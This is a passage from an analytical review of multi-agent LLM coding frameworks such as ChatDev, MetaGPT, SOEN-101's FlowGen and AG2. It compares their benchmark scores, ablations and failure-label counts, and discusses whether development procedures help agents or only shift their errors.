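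Independent studies have since compared ChatDev and MetaGPT using the same model for both, and ChatDev mostly did better. Hu and colleagues had the frameworks build 53 websites and games from detailed requirements, using GPT-4o-mini. ChatDev passed 63% of the basic website tests and 54% of the basic game tests, while MetaGPT passed 15% and 17%, and none of the advanced tests for websites or games. AgentVerse, another framework, got exactly the same website scores as MetaGPT, so a nearly empty page may be enough to pass 15% of the basic tests. ChatDev also beat MetaGPT with all six models on Liu and colleagues' web projects, but neither had a clear lead on Luo and colleagues' much larger Python projects.

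This does not establish that dialogue works better than documents. Liu and colleagues inspected MetaGPT's failures and attributed 44% of them to inconsistent code, such as missing files. In over 40% of those cases, the engineer agent had ignored the file structure that the architect prescribed. The architect's document was apparently usable, but nothing made the engineer follow it.

HumanEval scores can depend heavily on the set-up. With GPT-4o-mini, Hu and colleagues measured a Pass@1 of 88.4% for MetaGPT and 70.7% for ChatDev. Liu and colleagues used the same model on the same problems and got 50.6% for MetaGPT and 85.4% for ChatDev. They had not adapted MetaGPT to the benchmark, and its agents kept renaming the functions they were supposed to write. With GPT-4o, nearly 30% of MetaGPT's outputs had the wrong function name, which fails the tests even if the code is otherwise correct.

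ChatDev easily beat the single agent GPT-Engineer in Qian and colleagues' test. In Liu and colleagues' later test, however, GPT-Engineer met more requirements than ChatDev with five of the six models, and a plain prompt did so with four. With GPT-4o, ChatDev met 42.7% of the requirements at 19 cents per project, while the plain prompt met 45.9% for under two cents.

One of Liu and colleagues' cases shows how a detail can get lost in an ordered conversation. The user wanted a calculator that keeps only the last of several operators typed in a row. After discussing the design, ChatDev's agents told the programmer to write a function that "appends clicked operator to the display", without mentioning that only the last operator should be kept, and the program failed the test for this requirement. Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatDev's programmer misses requirements because it gets only general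 guidance from the executive. Their counts support this for only some models. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, they found no ChatDev program that left a requirement out entirely.

Both frameworks remain standard baselines. *TraceDev* (2026), a system that links requirements to code, used them in July 2026.

### Waterfall, test-driven development and Scrum

ChatDev and MetaGPT each adopted one way of organising a project. *SOEN-101* (Lin, Kim and Chen, 2024) compares three ways, using the same agents and nearly the same instructions. Its framework, FlowGen, has a requirements engineer, an architect, a developer and a tester.

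In the Waterfall version, the agents work in that order. In the test-driven version, the tester writes the tests after the design and before the code, so that the developer can write code to pass them. Scrum, a method in which human teams work in short cycles called sprints, adds meetings. Every agent reads the problem and posts a comment that the others can see, and a fifth agent, the Scrum master, turns the discussion into a task list. The agents then work in sequence and meet again at the end.

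In all three versions, the tester and the agent next in line review each document, and its writer then revises it. The tester writes about four to six tests per problem, without access to the benchmark's own tests, and the software runs them. If any fail, the developer gets a report and tries again, up to three times. If the code still fails, the team starts the whole process over.

Lin and colleagues ran each version five times on GPT-3.5. They used HumanEval, MBPP and the "ET" editions of both, which have the same problems but around 100 tests per problem.

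| Pass@1 (%) | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 64.4 | 49.8 | 77.5 | 53.9 |
| Waterfall | 69.5 | 59.4 | 76.3 | 51.1 |
| Test-driven development | 69.8 | 60.0 | 76.8 | 52.8 |
| Scrum | 75.2 | 65.5 | 82.5 | 56.7 |

Scrum scored 2.8 to 15.7 points higher than the direct prompt on every benchmark, and its scores varied least from run to run. Waterfall and test-driven development gained 5 to 10 points on the HumanEval problems but lost slightly on MBPP.

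Some of those losses come from code that is arguably too careful. One MBPP problem asks for a function that checks whether a dictionary is empty. The benchmark calls the function "my_dict" and mistakenly tests it on a set, a different data type. The Waterfall and test-driven teams renamed the function "is_dict_empty" and made it reject anything but a dictionary. A human colleague might approve of both changes, but either one fails the test. When Lin and colleagues corrected for such problems, FlowGen's scores rose above 90% on every benchmark, and its average lead over the direct prompt on MBPP was only 1.4%. Renaming also lowered MetaGPT's score on HumanEval. When agents rewrite a specification into their own documents, they can break its interface even if they improve its style.

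FlowGen appeared more robust to changes of model than the direct prompt. On two older versions of GPT-3.5, the direct prompt solved only 20% to 30% of HumanEval, while all three FlowGen teams scored about as well as before. The gap may reflect formatting more than programming ability. Formatting also shifted GPT-4's score in Hong and colleagues' tests, and a team that runs its own code will detect a reply that is not a valid program.

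### What happened without each activity

Lin and colleagues then removed one activity at a time. The table gives the change in Pass@1 in percentage points, first on HumanEval and then on MBPP.

| Activity removed | Waterfall | Test-driven development | Scrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | −1.2 / +0.7 | −2.9 / +1.9 | +1.0 / −1.9 |
| Design | −1.2 / −1.6 | −2.9 / +1.2 | +1.0 / +0.9 |
| Code review | −2.4 / +0.5 | −0.5 / +1.0 | −2.0 / +0.2 |
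| Testing | −39.0 / −23.7 | −11.9 / −17.3 | −14.2 / −26.5 |
| Sprint meetings | – | – | −1.6 / −3.1 |

Testing was the only stage that made a large difference. Without it, all three teams did worse on both benchmarks than the direct prompt, which also had no tests, and Waterfall solved just 30.5% of HumanEval. So the requirements, design and review stages alone produced worse answers than the unaided model, and adding testing more than made up for the loss. Renaming could be part of the explanation, since a test that calls the function by its required name would fail if the team had renamed it.

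However, removing "testing" takes away the tests, the error reports, the three attempts at repair and presumably the fresh starts that failed tests trigger. The ablation therefore cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the tests themselves rather than from the extra attempts.

The other activities changed the code in ways that Pass@1 does not measure. Removing design cut exception handling (code that deals with unexpected errors) by 20% to 43%, and removing code review cut it by 15% to 27%. FlowGen's programs also contained fewer "code smells", signs of poor style or likely faults that an automatic checker can find. These differences would be useful in software that people maintain for years, but they mostly don't show in the score for a short exercise, and in the dictionary problem they led to a failed answer.

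### Order, roles and tests

ChatDev's ablations shorten the chain but never rearrange it, so they cannot show whether its order matters. SOEN-101 comes closer to testing this by comparing waterfall with test-driven development, which differ mainly in whether the tester writes tests before or after the code. Their scores differ by 0.3 to 1.7 points, so the timing of the tests mattered little, at least for short functions.

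Scrum's advantage is harder to explain. It beat Waterfall by about six points on both HumanEval and MBPP, but removing its meetings lowered those scores by only 1.6 and 3.1 points. The prompts may account for some of the rest, because Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts' wording, for example from "requirement document" to "user story".

In *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation*, Ha, Kien and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on whole programs. They built three processes inside MetaGPT and had each write 11 small applications, such as Tetris and an expense tracker, with four models, for 132 runs. Their Waterfall process never sends work back to an earlier stage. Their V-Model pairs each stage of development with a matching stage of testing, and their Agile version repeats the full cycle in sprints. When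 people tested the programs, the median failure rate was 40% for Agile, 90% for the V-Model and 100% for Waterfall, so at least half of the Waterfall programs failed every manual test.

The V-Model used about as many tokens as Agile or more, so extra computation alone does not explain Agile's lead. A more likely reason is that Agile's agents could return to faulty work. But the statistical support is weak (p = 0.041, the least significant of five measures), and Ha and colleagues call the gain in quality tentative. Lin and colleagues' Waterfall, which does return test failures to the developer, did far better against Scrum than Ha and colleagues' Waterfall did against Agile. How a process responds to failure may therefore matter more than which stage comes first.

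ChatDev's quality score fell by almost half without roles, while FlowGen did almost as well without its requirements engineer or its architect. These results from the two main studies seem to conflict, but the experiments tested different things. Qian and colleagues removed every role description at once from teams that wrote whole programs, whereas Lin and colleagues removed one activity at a time from teams that wrote single, fully specified functions. Role instructions could well matter for an open-ended request and be redundant for a precise one.

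ChatDev and SOEN-101 both report that testing helps, though they differ on how much. Running the code raised ChatDev's executability from 0.81 to 0.88, and FlowGen beat a direct prompt only when it ran the code. But testing does not require a team. Lin and colleagues also ran CodeT, in which one model writes several programs and several tests, then submits the program that agrees best with the tests. CodeT scored 75.7% on HumanEval, compared with 75.2% for Scrum, and Scrum did significantly better than CodeT on only one of the four benchmarks, MBPP. Adding CodeT's selection step to Scrum raised its HumanEval score to 79.3%, so the team contributed something that tests alone did not. By 2025, a plain prompt to GPT-4o scored 89% on HumanEval in Liu and colleagues' test, and ChatDev's chain of conversations added less than two percentage points.

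## The case that procedures help only modestly: interventions on ChatDev and AG2

ChatDev's designers tested their procedure by removing parts of it, while Cemri and colleagues tightened it and measured the effect. They did the same with a small team that solves maths problems in AG2, an open-source framework for building agents. They kept the underlying model and the user's request the same throughout. Every change raised the average score, though some gains were tiny. ChatDev still failed more than half of its programming tasks after the more successful change, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that reliable teams will need more fundamental redesign.

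They cite Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about disasters in high-risk industries, to argue that even capable people can fail catastrophically in a badly designed organisation. They expect the same of agents, so better models alone would not make a team reliable.

In one example, a user asked ChatDev for a standard version of Wordle, the word-guessing game, with a daily five-letter word. ChatDev wrote a program that drew its words from a small fixed list. The researchers then asked explicitly for a new random word each day and no fixed word bank. ChatDev used a fixed list again, and the new program also accepted invalid input.

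Cemri and colleagues blame ChatDev's design for this because the second request was clear. But the model could equally be at fault, and only testing GPT-4o on the same request without ChatDev would show which. The second request is also harder than it may seem, because a program without a word list needs another source of words, such as an online dictionary.

### Knowing what another agent needs

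Cemri and colleagues also argue that agents misjudge what other agents need to know. An agent has to infer this from the conversation and often passes on too little, whereas a person handing work to a colleague usually has some idea of what the colleague already knows and still needs to know.

Several of their recorded runs fit this description. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, a supervisor agent directs a separate agent for each app. In one run, the phone agent had the username format required for login but did not send it to the supervisor, which did not request it. The logins kept failing until the task failed. In another run, the Spotify agent requested an access token, a temporary key that a service issues after login. The supervisor looked up the account passwords, and the team used a password as the token.

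HyperAgent, a team of agents that repairs software, had a similar problem even though its planner sends requests in a fixed form with one field for background and one for instructions. While the team was working on a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, the navigator agent thought of a possible fix but sent the planner only excerpts of the existing code. Later in the run, the executor agent said its output was just an example, but the planner thanked it for running the tests. A form can require an agent to report a fix or state whether a test really ran, but only if the designer foresaw the need for that information.

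It is less clear how many failures this explains. Withheld information and failure to ask for clarification together account for less than 8% of the labels in MAST, and the most common failure mode between agents, a mismatch between reasoning and action, can arise within a single agent. The labels may understate the problem, since Cemri and colleagues note that missing information can have several causes that look alike in a transcript. None of the changes they tested told agents to consider what their partners already knew, so the experiments provide no evidence for or against this part of their argument.

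### Two changes to ChatDev

The researchers noticed that ChatDev's chief product officer agent sometimes ended its discussion with the chief executive before addressing all the user's constraints. They rewrote the role prompts so that only the superior agent could end a discussion. They also wanted the agents that check the work to look for edge cases, the unusual situations in which programs tend to break.

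The original prompts described each agent's profession in general terms and said that the agent and its partner shared an interest in completing the task. The new prompts state each agent's primary responsibility, and most also name its superior. The chief executive may "make final decisions and terminate conversations when appropriate". The tester must check edge cases and special cases specific to the task, not only superficial ones. On the chess task, the new tester might try to castle while the king is in check, whereas the old one might only have confirmed that a pawn moves.

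The published prompts are less strict than this description suggests. They give the chief executive the authority to end a discussion but do not explicitly forbid the other agents from ending one. The appendix includes new prompts for five roles, but not for the chief product officer, whose behaviour led to the change.

The other change turned ChatDev's workflow into a loop. Its phases normally run in one direction, so a fault that survives code review moves on with the program. In the version Cemri and colleagues tested, the phases repeat until the chief technology officer agent confirms that the team has satisfied all the reviews, or until they reach a limit on the number of rounds. That confirmation depends on what the reviewers noticed, so if none of them thought of castling, the chief technology officer can correctly confirm that every review comment has been addressed even though the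 chess program is incomplete.

They tested both changes with GPT-4o on 32 programming tasks, ranging from a two-player chess game to a body-mass-index calculator, and on HumanEval.

| Version of ChatDev | Tasks solved, of 32 | Success rate | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewritten role prompts | 11 | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| Loop with final approval | 13 | 40.6% | 91.5% |

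Cemri and colleagues give only percentages. The counts in the table are those percentages multiplied by 32. The gains amount to only a few tasks, with the rewritten prompts solving three more than the original and the loop solving five more.

### Could the ChatDev gains be chance?

The paper contains no significance test for ChatDev, but the counts allow a rough one. In a paired test, only the tasks whose outcome changed are informative. If a change to the procedure had no real effect, each of those tasks would be as likely to go from success to failure as the other way, like a coin toss. In the most favourable case, the rewritten prompts fixed three tasks and broke none, and the loop fixed five and broke none. The probability that all the coins land the same way is then:

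$$p_{\text{prompts}} = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.25 \qquad p_{\text{loop}} = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

The factor of two allows for a result in either direction. Neither value is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and any broken task would weaken the evidence. For example, if the loop fixed six tasks and broke one, the net gain would still be five, but *p* would be 0.125.

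The gains may well be real, but 32 tasks are too few to establish that. Even a change that caused no new failures would have had to fix six tasks, a gain of almost 19 points, for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

The choice of tasks also matters. The unmodified ChatDev solved 33.3% of ProgramDev, a slightly different set of 30 tasks. The two baselines differ by about eight points, nearly as much as ChatDev gained from the rewritten prompts.

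On HumanEval, the two interventions helped ChatDev solve about one and three more problems, respectively, out of 164. ChatDev had little room to improve because the original version already scored 89.6%, close to what GPT-4o scored with a plain prompt in Liu and colleagues' test.

### Different accounts of the same gain

The paper gives two explanations for the 15.6-point improvement from the loop. The main text attributes it to an additional verification step, which checked the program against the user's overall aims as well as checking the code. The appendix attributes it to the new topology, the pattern in which agents pass work to each other. Both may describe the same experiment, since the chief technology officer's approval is a kind of check. But the first explanation suggests that designers should add a better check, and the second that they should let the team revise its work more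 often.

The two accounts also differ on which tasks were used. The main text refers to the 30 ProgramDev tasks, and the appendix refers to the set of 32. The appendix must be right about the tasks, because a gain of 15.6 points matches five tasks out of 32. With 30 tasks, a gain of four would be 13.3 points and a gain of five would be 16.7.

The 9.4 points from the rewritten prompts also have more than one explanation. The introduction attributes them to giving the chief executive the final say, and a later section to better role specifications alone. But the same rewrite told the tester to look for edge cases, which is a change to verification.

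Some sources also give ChatDev's improvement as 14%, a figure that probably comes from the paper's first version. It does not fit the published results, because a gain of four tasks out of 32 would be 12.5 percentage points and a gain of five would be 15.6. The taxonomy in the workshop paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 failure modes in four categories, while the version that Cemri and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has 14 in three.

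### Three roles for a maths problem

The AG2 experiment is larger and includes significance tests. In the original set-up, one agent presents a maths problem and an assistant solves it. The assistant can write Python code and have it run. The problems come from *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark made by altering school maths questions in eight ways, such as changing the numbers or adding irrelevant facts. Cemri and colleagues drew 200 of these problems at random and ran each set-up six times.

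The first intervention improved the prompt without adding any agents. The new version has clearer headings, advice to take a moment to breathe deeply, and an instruction for the assistant to verify its solution step by step, in a separate section, before giving the final answer.

They also built a team with three specialised roles. A problem solver reasons in words, a coder works only through Python, and a verifier compares their solutions and gives the final answer. The verifier must wait until it has both solutions and may not rely on values that another agent has assumed.

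In one printed example, the agents work out how many times Sara must mow the lawn to buy a jacket and two pairs of shoes that cost $320 in total. She has $100 saved, has earned $50 by babysitting, and gets $10 per mowing. The problem solver subtracts $150 from $320 and divides the remaining $170 by $10, which gives 17. The verifier calls on the coder, whose program also gives 17. The problem solver praises the teamwork, and the verifier accepts the answer.

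The second solution was less independent than it appears. The coder's instructions were to work independently of the other agents' solutions, but it had seen the first answer and said, before the program ran, that the result should be 17. Its program also rounds down. If Sara had needed $175, she would have had to mow 18 times, but the program would still have printed 17. Nobody noticed the error because the numbers in this problem divide evenly.

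| Accuracy on 200 problems (%) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75 ± 1.94 | 84.25 ± 1.86 |
| Improved prompt | 89.75 ± 1.44 | 89.00 ± 1.38 |
| Three specialised roles | 85.50 ± 1.18 | 88.83 ± 1.51 |

Giving the original pair of agents a better prompt raised accuracy by about five points with both models, or roughly ten problems out of 200. Dividing the work among three specialists did almost as well with GPT-4o, but with the older GPT-4 it added only 0.75 points, which Cemri and colleagues found was not significant (p = 0.4).

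For GPT-4o, they report p = 0.03 for both changes, using a Wilcoxon test, which compares runs by rank. If they paired the six runs of each new set-up with the six original ones, 0.03 is the lowest value the test can give, and it means the new set-up scored higher in every pair. The improvement is then unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. But repeating the same 200 problems gives little evidence of how the set-ups would do on other problems. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) illustrates the risk by re-examining a different benchmark, made of altered school maths questions. Once the analysis allowed for differences between questions, the effect the benchmark was known for was significant in only eight of 20 models.

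Cemri and colleagues also used their automated judge to count failure labels before and after the changes. They conclude that changing the topology reduced failures more than changing the prompts did, in both AG2 and ChatDev. In AG2, however, accuracy was higher with the improved prompt than with the new topology for both models.

### Questions that have no answer

Much of the AG2 gain could come from a single added rule. One of the eight alterations in GSM-Plus removes a fact that the question needs. In one example, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a table-tennis session and "more points" in the second, and the question asks for his total. The correct response is that the question cannot be answered.

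The original AG2 prompt did not cover problems that lack necessary data. It called for an answer in a box, and the agent presenting the problem kept telling the assistant to continue. Both new set-ups included a rule to answer "None" to such problems. This rule is useful, but it addresses a peculiarity of the benchmark more than the way agents work together.

This effect could account for as many as four of the five percentage points that GPT-4 gained from the improved prompt. About 25 of 200 randomly chosen questions should lack a necessary fact. GPT-4 working alone scores 67.5% on such questions and 85.6% overall, according to the benchmark's project page, *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Evaluating the Robustness of LLMs*. If it did equally badly on them in AG2, it would miss about eight, and a rule that fixed all eight would raise its total score by four points.

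The team with three roles had the same rule but gained only 0.75 points with GPT-4, which is evidence against so large an effect. Either the rule helped less than the estimate allows, or dividing the work into roles caused new errors on the other questions. Accuracy for each type of question would show which.

Li and colleagues did publish such a breakdown for a similar technique. They prompted a single GPT-3.5 model to list the relevant facts, solve the problem in small steps and check after each step whether it had the answer. Overall accuracy rose to 65.5%, from 62.9% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On questions that were unanswerable because a fact was missing, it rose from 40.8% to 54.2%. Those questions make up an eighth of the benchmark, so they account for about 1.7 of the 2.6 points gained. More careful prompting can therefore help most with unanswerable questions, even without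 a team of agents.

GPT-4 alone also scored slightly higher overall (85.6%) than the original AG2 pair (84.75%). The prompts and the selections of questions differed, so the small gap means little, but the scores don't suggest that the pair did better than the single model.

### Separating roles from checks

Cemri and colleagues suggest that clear roles and better prompts can reduce failures. Their experiments cannot show how much the roles contribute, because every version that changed the roles also changed the checks. ChatDev's new prompts clarified who was in charge and demanded more thorough testing. The loop gave the chief technology officer a new duty and the team more chances to revise. In AG2, the three roles were introduced with a verifier and the rule about missing data.

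The improved AG2 prompt produced the most consistent gain of all the changes. It comes closest to testing verification alone because it added no roles, but it combined the verification section with the rule about missing data and a clearer layout.

A cleaner experiment would keep the checks and remove only the division of labour. *MASTA* (2026) describes such an ablation for a team that models security protocols with Tamarin, a program that checks whether a protocol has its intended properties. Normally a separate agent, the arbiter, reviews the others' work. In the ablation, each agent reviews its own output, using the arbiter's instructions and Tamarin's result when available, and revises the output if it fails. In a similar experiment on ChatDev, the programmer would check its own code against the tester's new instructions. If the success rate stayed at 34.4%, the benefit would come from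 the instructions rather than from having a separate tester.

*InterveneBench* (2026) tested division of work and critic agents separately on newer models, though on a different kind of task, designing studies that measure the effects of social policies. One version of its team had only the agents that divide up the planning, and another had everything except the critics. Both division of work and critics improved the results, but how much each helped depended on the model. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 gained more from the division of work than the Claude models did, while the critics mattered more for Claude Sonnet models and DeepSeek-V3.2.

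This suggests that the ChatDev and AG2 results may not carry over directly to current models, though it is not a repeat of those experiments, which used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, models from 2023 and 2024. The AG2 results already depended somewhat on the model, since the three roles helped GPT-4o but barely helped GPT-4.

### Small edits and deeper redesign

Gains of this size can still be worth having. Rewriting a few paragraphs of instructions takes little work, and in AG2 it cut GPT-4's error rate by about a third, from 15.25% to 10.25%. With new prompts alone, ChatDev went from 8 working programs to 11. Either improvement would be useful to a company that runs thousands of similar tasks, especially if it had no better model to switch to. The loop is harder to judge because extra rounds cost money and the comparison covers only accuracy.

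*More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes this practical view of the study. It recommends better role descriptions, stronger verification and standard communication protocols, and suggests having agents ask for clarification when their confidence is low. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the company's founder, has a personal investment in AG2.

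How much a modest gain is worth depends on what happens to the failures. In a maths exercise with an answer key, fewer errors are better. Someone who asks ChatDev for a chess program will be disappointed less often with the loop in place, but has to test the program either way. Even with the loop, the team failed on 19 of 32 tasks.

Cemri and colleagues have weaker evidence for their inference that deeper redesign is the answer. They tested no such redesign, and the limited effect of small changes would also be expected if the model were the main obstacle. They want fundamental changes in the organisation of agents, communication protocols, the management of context (what each agent gets to see) and verification. For verification, they propose looking up existing implementations, testing throughout the work, and checking both the details of the code and the user's broader aims.

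Much of this would be a more thorough standard operating procedure, so their disagreement with Hong and colleagues is partly about how demanding a procedure has to be. They also don't clearly distinguish a small fix from a redesign in their own experiment, since they describe the loop as a fundamental change to ChatDev's topology but present the result as evidence that simple fixes are insufficient.

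Manus, a commercial agent platform, solved 60% of the 30 ProgramDev tasks, against 33.3% for ChatDev, so better results were possible. But outsiders cannot see Manus's full transcripts or tell which model it runs on, so its lead could come from a better procedure, a better model or both.

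## The case that procedures move failures elsewhere

Cemri and colleagues judged their changes to ChatDev and AG2 mainly by how often the teams succeeded, so their results don't settle whether a rule against one kind of error causes another. People who hold the third view of procedures expect it to. For example, a team that must stop after its last stage can't keep exchanging thanks, but it may stop with half the chess rules missing. A programmer agent that follows a detailed design leaves fewer gaps, but it may add restrictions nobody asked for. A moved failure is an error like these, which the procedure itself causes at a later stage or in another form.

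Some rules make new kinds of error possible. In *Ask Your Advisor*, agents worked on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. When something other than the agent decided when to consult a stronger model, a substantial part of the failures involved agents ignoring the advice, which can't happen when an agent works alone. The study only describes the failures that remained, so it doesn't show that the consultations caused any run to fail.

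### MetaGPT and ChatDev on the same tasks

Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT and ChatDev with GPT-4o on the same 100 programming tasks. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and in misalignment between agents, but 1.56 times as many in verification. They suggest that MetaGPT's procedures keep agents on task and in their roles, while ChatDev emphasizes checking more, with separate phases for review and testing. MetaGPT also has a tester, so the presence of checking alone doesn't explain the difference.

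Having far fewer design and misalignment failures did not lead to many more working programs. The published percentages imply that MetaGPT completed 12 of the 30 tasks in the earlier set, also with GPT-4o, and ChatDev completed 10.

Cemri and colleagues also report how many runs had each failure mode for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the much weaker CodeLlama-7b. Each column covers 100 runs, and one run can have several labels.

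| | Qwen, ChatDev | Qwen, MetaGPT | CodeLlama, ChatDev | CodeLlama, MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 35 | 12 | 76 | 94 |
| Step repetition | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Unawareness of termination conditions | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| No or incomplete verification | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |
| Incorrect verification | 12 | 32 | 69 | 56 |
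| **All system design labels** | 230 | 51 | 361 | 304 |
| **All misalignment labels** | 34 | 32 | 279 | 139 |
| **All verification labels** | 29 | 130 | 161 | 137 |
| **All labels** | 293 | 213 | 801 | 580 |

With Qwen, MetaGPT had 80 fewer failure labels than ChatDev. Labels for step repetition and unawareness of termination conditions fell from a combined 190 in ChatDev to 38 in MetaGPT, while labels for the other 12 failure modes rose from 103 to 175. The automated judge makes mistakes, but far too few to explain changes as large as 94 labels to 3 or 1 to 47.

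Those two pairs of numbers are the table's most convincing sign that a failure moved. ChatDev's agents have to signal that a conversation is over, which models often fail to do correctly, and in 94 runs they continued without recognising when to stop. Only three MetaGPT runs had that problem, but 47 ended before the work was complete. A fixed sequence of stages would explain both MetaGPT results, since it ends whether or not the program is finished.

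MAST classifies premature termination as a verification failure, so MetaGPT's large verification total includes labels for runs that ended too early. Excluding those labels, MetaGPT still had 83 verification labels, compared with 28 for ChatDev.

CodeLlama is a counterexample, because with this model MetaGPT had fewer labels than ChatDev in all three categories, so failures didn't shift from one category to another. This is only weak evidence against the third view, though, because both teams did so badly. ChatDev averaged eight labels per run, and nearly every run of either team repeated steps. Within the design category, MetaGPT did disobey the task specification more often than ChatDev, in 94 runs compared with 76.

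Another possible reading of the Qwen result is that MetaGPT's checking had a weakness that better models did not fix, whereas ChatDev's reviews began to work once the model was good enough. Changing from CodeLlama to Qwen cut ChatDev's verification labels from 161 to 29, but MetaGPT's only fell from 137 to 130. MetaGPT also had many verification failures with both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

If so, the two frameworks differed in two separate ways, how well they kept agents on course and how well they checked the result, and errors did not move from one category to the other. Designers could then get both benefits by combining MetaGPT's documents with ChatDev's reviews. A failure that moves is harder to avoid, because the rule that prevents the first failure also introduces the second. The comparison cannot show which reading is correct, since both teams follow a procedure and the two procedures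 differ in many ways.

### What the labels leave out

Failures can also move into types that MAST does not cover. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures from research papers and GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, into 65 types. Under its mapping, 63% of the GitHub cases belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. Many of those faults arise when people build and maintain agent systems, so they would not appear in a run that writes a chess program. Still, MetaGPT's lower count, 213 labels to ChatDev's 293, shows only that it had fewer failures of the 14 kinds in MAST.

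Verification labels also vary in how closely they are linked to failure. Cemri and colleagues found them in many successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to single agents that diagnose faults in computer systems and found a much closer link between these labels and failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. MetaGPT's 101 additional verification labels could therefore reflect many failed programs or very few, and Cemri and colleagues do not report how many of those runs succeeded.

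### A waterfall team that writes whole classes

A better test compares a procedure with no procedure, using the same model and tasks. Shafin, Rafi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation*, with 100 Python tasks from the ClassEval benchmark. Each task asks for a class, a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it. A shopping cart class, for example, might store the items and have functions for adding an item and calculating the total.

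The task description gives the name of the class and a specification for each function. An average of 33 tests check the resulting class, which passes only if all its functions pass. These tasks are harder than HumanEval's single-function tasks because the functions have to work together, though a class is still much smaller than a complete program.

In the direct condition, the model wrote the class straight from the task description. In the full procedure, four agents followed SOEN-101's waterfall order, from requirements and design to code and tests, using prompts adapted from that study. As in SOEN-101, the agents reviewed each other's documents, and the developer had up to three attempts to fix the code. The tester wrote at least five test cases per function.

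The tester received the original task description, but the architect worked mainly from the requirements document and the developer mainly from the design. If the design left out an instruction, the code could leave it out too, unless the tester noticed.

Shafin and colleagues also ran three variants, each without one stage. The table shows how many of the 100 classes passed all their tests.

| | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
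|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 35 | 46 | 21 |
| Full procedure | 21 | 32 | 22 |
| Without requirements | 23 | 29 | 24 |
| Without design | 21 | 31 | 29 |
| Without testing | 22 | 19 | 17 |

With the full procedure, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 each succeeded on 14 fewer classes, and Haiku succeeded on one more. Each model wrote only one version of each class per condition, so small differences mean little. Each drop of 14 is close to the usual threshold in a rough significance test. The two drops together are more persuasive than either alone, but all three models date from 2024 or early 2025.

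The paper's abstract reports different figures, with falls of 37.8% and 39.8% and a gain of 9.5% for Haiku, because it averages results over the full procedure and the three reduced variants. With the full procedure alone, the falls are 40% and 30% and the gain is 5%. DeepSeek-V3's average fall is larger than its fall with the full procedure mainly because the average includes the variant without testing, which solved only 19 classes.

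### From missing code to wrong logic

Shafin and colleagues then inspected every failed class by hand. They compared the code with the task description, the tests and a correct reference solution, and sorted the problems by cause. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the direct prompt and the second is for the full procedure.

| Classes with the problem, of 100 | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
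|---|---|---|---|
| Missing code | 4 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 50 → 2 |
| Wrong logic | 35 → 51 | 29 → 52 | 18 → 43 |
| Over-strict input checks | 0 → 9 | 0 → 6 | 0 → 6 |
| Output in the wrong form | 23 → 26 | 21 → 23 | 13 → 22 |
| Faults in the benchmark itself | 47 → 59 | 52 → 49 | 24 → 49 |

"Wrong logic" here is what Shafin and colleagues call semantic failure. Some of the numbers in their prose differ from those in their detailed count. The 54 cases they report for Haiku come from the variant without requirements, and they write that DeepSeek-V3's missing-code cases fell from 10, but the detailed count has a starting figure of 1.

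The procedure nearly eliminated missing code. Haiku benefited most, since in 49 of its 100 direct answers the tests could not find the class they needed. But wrong logic became more common with all three models, and so did over-strict input checks, which reject values the task allows. In the shopping-cart example, a developer agent might make the program report an error whenever someone sets an item's quantity to zero. That check may be sensible in a real shop, but the program fails the test if the task uses zero to remove an item.

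Python's error messages support this part of the result without relying on judgment. Python raises a ValueError when a function receives a value it cannot accept, and programmers often raise it themselves to reject input. With the full procedure, the number of classes with a ValueError rose from 7 to 25 for GPT-4o-mini, from 7 to 24 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 3 to 22 for Haiku.

The design document may encourage developers to add over-strict checks. Across the three models, there were 21 cases with the full procedure and 12 without design, though these numbers are small. Haiku also passed more classes without design than in any other condition. Leaving out the requirements stage made little difference (18 cases). Testing did not cause the over-strict checks, as there were 26 cases without it.

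Removing testing brought back some of the missing-code failures. They rose from 2 to 17 for Haiku and from 1 to 10 for GPT-4o-mini, and six of GPT-4o-mini's 10 were functions with the wrong name. Without testing, DeepSeek-V3 lost 13 classes and Haiku lost five, but GPT-4o-mini gained one.

Shafin and colleagues conclude that testing also introduces new reasoning failures, but their counts give little support for this. Wrong logic appeared in 51 of GPT-4o-mini's classes with testing and 50 without, compared with 52 and 53 for DeepSeek-V3 and 43 and 39 for Haiku. A simpler explanation for Haiku's small difference is that 15 more of its classes had missing code without testing, which left fewer complete classes in which wrong logic could appear.

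They also describe the procedure's code as cleaner and more maintainable. An automatic checker found fewer style inconsistencies with all three models. But under the full procedure, maintainability problems per line fell by only 3% for GPT-4o-mini and rose by 3% and 5% for the other two. Adaptability problems, which make code harder to change later, rose for all three. Any gain in maintainability therefore does little to make up for the lost classes.

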